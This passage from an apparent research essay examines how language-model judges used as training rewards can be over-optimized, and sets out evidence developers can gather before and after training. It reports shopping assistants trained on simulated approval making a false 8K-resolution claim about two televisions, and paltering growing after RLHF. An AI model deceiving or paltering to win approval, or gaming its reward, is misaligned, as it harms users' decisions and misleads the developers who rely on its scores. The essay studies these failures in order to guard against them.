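The clearest recent example of over-optimization comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained shopping assistants on the approval of a language model playing the customer. The paper also calculated how much the customer gained. Not buying counted as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. Buying a suitable product counted as the lowest price for a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough counted as 0.8.

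As Liang and colleagues trained an assistant, the simulated customer's satisfaction rose steadily while the value of the purchases fell below zero. In one sample, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, although neither did. When the simulated customer saw the outcome of the purchase before giving a rating, satisfaction and value rose together. In an online study, people made better choices with assistants trained this way and were more satisfied with them. The equivalent for study notes would be to ask students for a rating after they had used the notes and seen their results.

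A check that looks only for false sentences would miss paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines paltering in a similar marketplace. After RLHF, paltering did nearly twice as much harm to users' decisions as before, and it became the most harmful of the techniques studied.

Other work shows that a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a reward. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores for four answers to each of 5,000 prompts with a set of reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have given.

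The gap arises because some prompts lead to better answers than others, and the judge's scores reflect this. But many training methods generate several answers to one prompt and reward each relative to the rest, so the judge must distinguish between answers to the same prompt. Ties are also a problem because, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves, a judge that gives every answer in a group the same score adds nothing to the ranking. GPT-5 gave the same score to 67 percent of pairs of similar answers. A developer could therefore believe that training was rewarding clarity when it was only rewarding correct answers.

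Asking the judge to compare two answers directly reduces ties. In a separate test with pairs of answers, this raised the improvement achieved from 21 to 61 percent of what was possible. Landesberg tested only selection by a fixed judge, so these results don't show what would happen during training.

Small differences in a judge's accuracy on two kinds of text can reverse the result. Suppose a judge recognizes 90 percent of good answers and 95 percent of bad ones, and a new method raises the share of good answers from 63 to 65 percent. Schultzberg calculates that if the judge recognizes only 87 percent of the new method's good answers, the measured share falls by 0.25 points even though the answers improved. Scoring more answers does not reduce this error. A judge that slightly overrates optimized text would create a false gain in the same way.

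Much of the research on using model judges as rewards relies on another model for the final check. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures a judge's accuracy separately from its usefulness in training, as a developer should. But it uses GPT-OSS-120B to grade the trained models, and one of its two training judges, GPT-OSS-20B, comes from the same family. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses GPT-OSS-120B as the standard for evaluating both the judges and the models they train. Such experiments can reveal a gap between a weak judge and a strong one, but they can't tell us whether people benefit.

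### What to ask for before training

A developer who wants to use a reader model's score as a reward should provide seven kinds of evidence.

1. A human gain measured on text from the trained system. Training changes the text, so a gain from an earlier version may not last. The people and questions must also have played no part in adjusting the reward.
2. Human gains at several strengths of training. In the invented example, a test of the lightly trained notes alone would have supported using the reward, and a test of the heavily trained ones alone would have hidden its early benefit. Three versions are the minimum for seeing a rise followed by a fall. People should read them in random order, for the same reasons as in OpenAI's math experiment.
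3. A test with misleading text. The same system should write some notes that misstate the ruling and some that are true but misleading, and students should try to spot the errors. Otherwise, nobody will know whether the new style also makes mistakes more believable.
4. Gains on held-out reader models from other training lineages. If they don't gain, the developer can fix the reward before paying for a human trial.
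5. Controls for wording, length and format, since training may have raised the score through style alone.
6. A report of where models and people disagree. If second-language readers lose while others gain, more training on the same reward may make their loss larger.
7. A written rule for testing again and stopping. The developer should set it before training starts, because it is hard to abandon a run whose score is still rising.

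For the last item, the company could test students each time the model's score has risen by another 5 points. Suppose 320 students read the latest version, another 320 read the previous one, and the students' scores have a standard deviation of 18 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in average scores would then be about 2.8 points either side of the measured difference. If the company continues only when that interval excludes a loss of more than 2 points, students must score at least 0.8 points higher on average with the latest version than with the previous one. In the invented example, this rule would allow light training but reject medium training, and the company would go back to the lightly trained version.

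Testing has to continue after release. Schultzberg points out that once a company relies on a model's score alone, it stops collecting the results that would show the score no longer works. He recommends sending a random share of the accepted changes to a human test. If 80 students a month read each version, the company will have the 320 it needs for each version after four months. It should also test again whenever it replaces the writing program, the reader model or the kind of document.

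Published work supports some of these requirements better than others.

| Evidence | What published work supports | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Human gain on trained text | People's accuracy changed as models trained, on math solutions, passages and programs | That study notes behave the same way |
| Several strengths | Simulated customers did worse as training continued | That people's comprehension also rises and then falls |
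| Misleading text | People approved more wrong answers after training, in disputed or flawed experiments | How large the effect is with sound training |
| Held-out models | Models from different families can benefit from text that people can't read | That a failure on held-out models predicts a failure with people |
| Wording and length controls | Judges respond to format and length | That the controls identify rewards that will harm readers |
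| Disagreement report | Averages hide opposite errors in simulated users | That training makes these errors larger |
| Re-testing and stopping | Random human tests are needed to detect changes in accepted cases | The 5-point steps, the 2-point limit and the sample sizes |

### Uses that need less evidence

The case against these requirements is that they take time and money, while readers need clearer text now. One comparison with 640 students costs $6,400 at the pay and reading time assumed for the staged trial, and the company may have replaced its model by the time the results arrive. US drug regulators also accept surrogates before the evidence is complete when they grant some drugs accelerated approval, although *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that many of these drugs never receive full approval.

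Leaving a model's score out of the reward can also make text worse for human readers. In OpenAI's math experiment, solutions became nearly unintelligible when the reward didn't include a verifier's score. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correctness, their model gave more correct answers about the passages, but its arguments were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. A reward with known faults may well be better than one that doesn't encourage clarity at all.

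The evidence should be stronger when the score has more influence over the text, because the possible losses can be larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak reward has a 70 percent chance of helping students by 3 points and a 30 percent chance of hurting them by 2. The average effect is a gain of 1.5 points (0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2), so the company could reasonably use the reward without waiting for a full trial. A strong reward with the same odds might help by 4 points or hurt by 15, for an average loss of 1.7 points.

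| Use | What the score decides | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Which texts an editor looks at | The score falls when someone adds known faults |
| Filtering | Which finished texts the company keeps | Human results for random samples of kept and rejected texts |
| Limited reward | A small part of the training reward, up to a fixed level | A human gain at that level, a test with misleading text, and a stopping rule |
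| Main reward | Most of what training aims for | All seven items, and agreement between model gains and human gains across several methods |

Monitoring is the safest use of a model score because an error only wastes an editor's time or leaves a fault uncorrected. Filtering is riskier, and the risk grows with the number of candidates. The highest-scoring of three versions is probably an ordinary text, but with 10,000 versions the top score may go to one that the model happens to overrate.

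The company can limit the reward so that it stops increasing above the highest model score tested on people, which might be 68 in the invented example. This limit doesn't control how training reaches that score. Notes with average organization and 2 points of compression would also score 68 with the model, but students using them would score only 47. The company therefore has to test notes from the system it trained with the limit, even if other notes with the same model score have already helped students.
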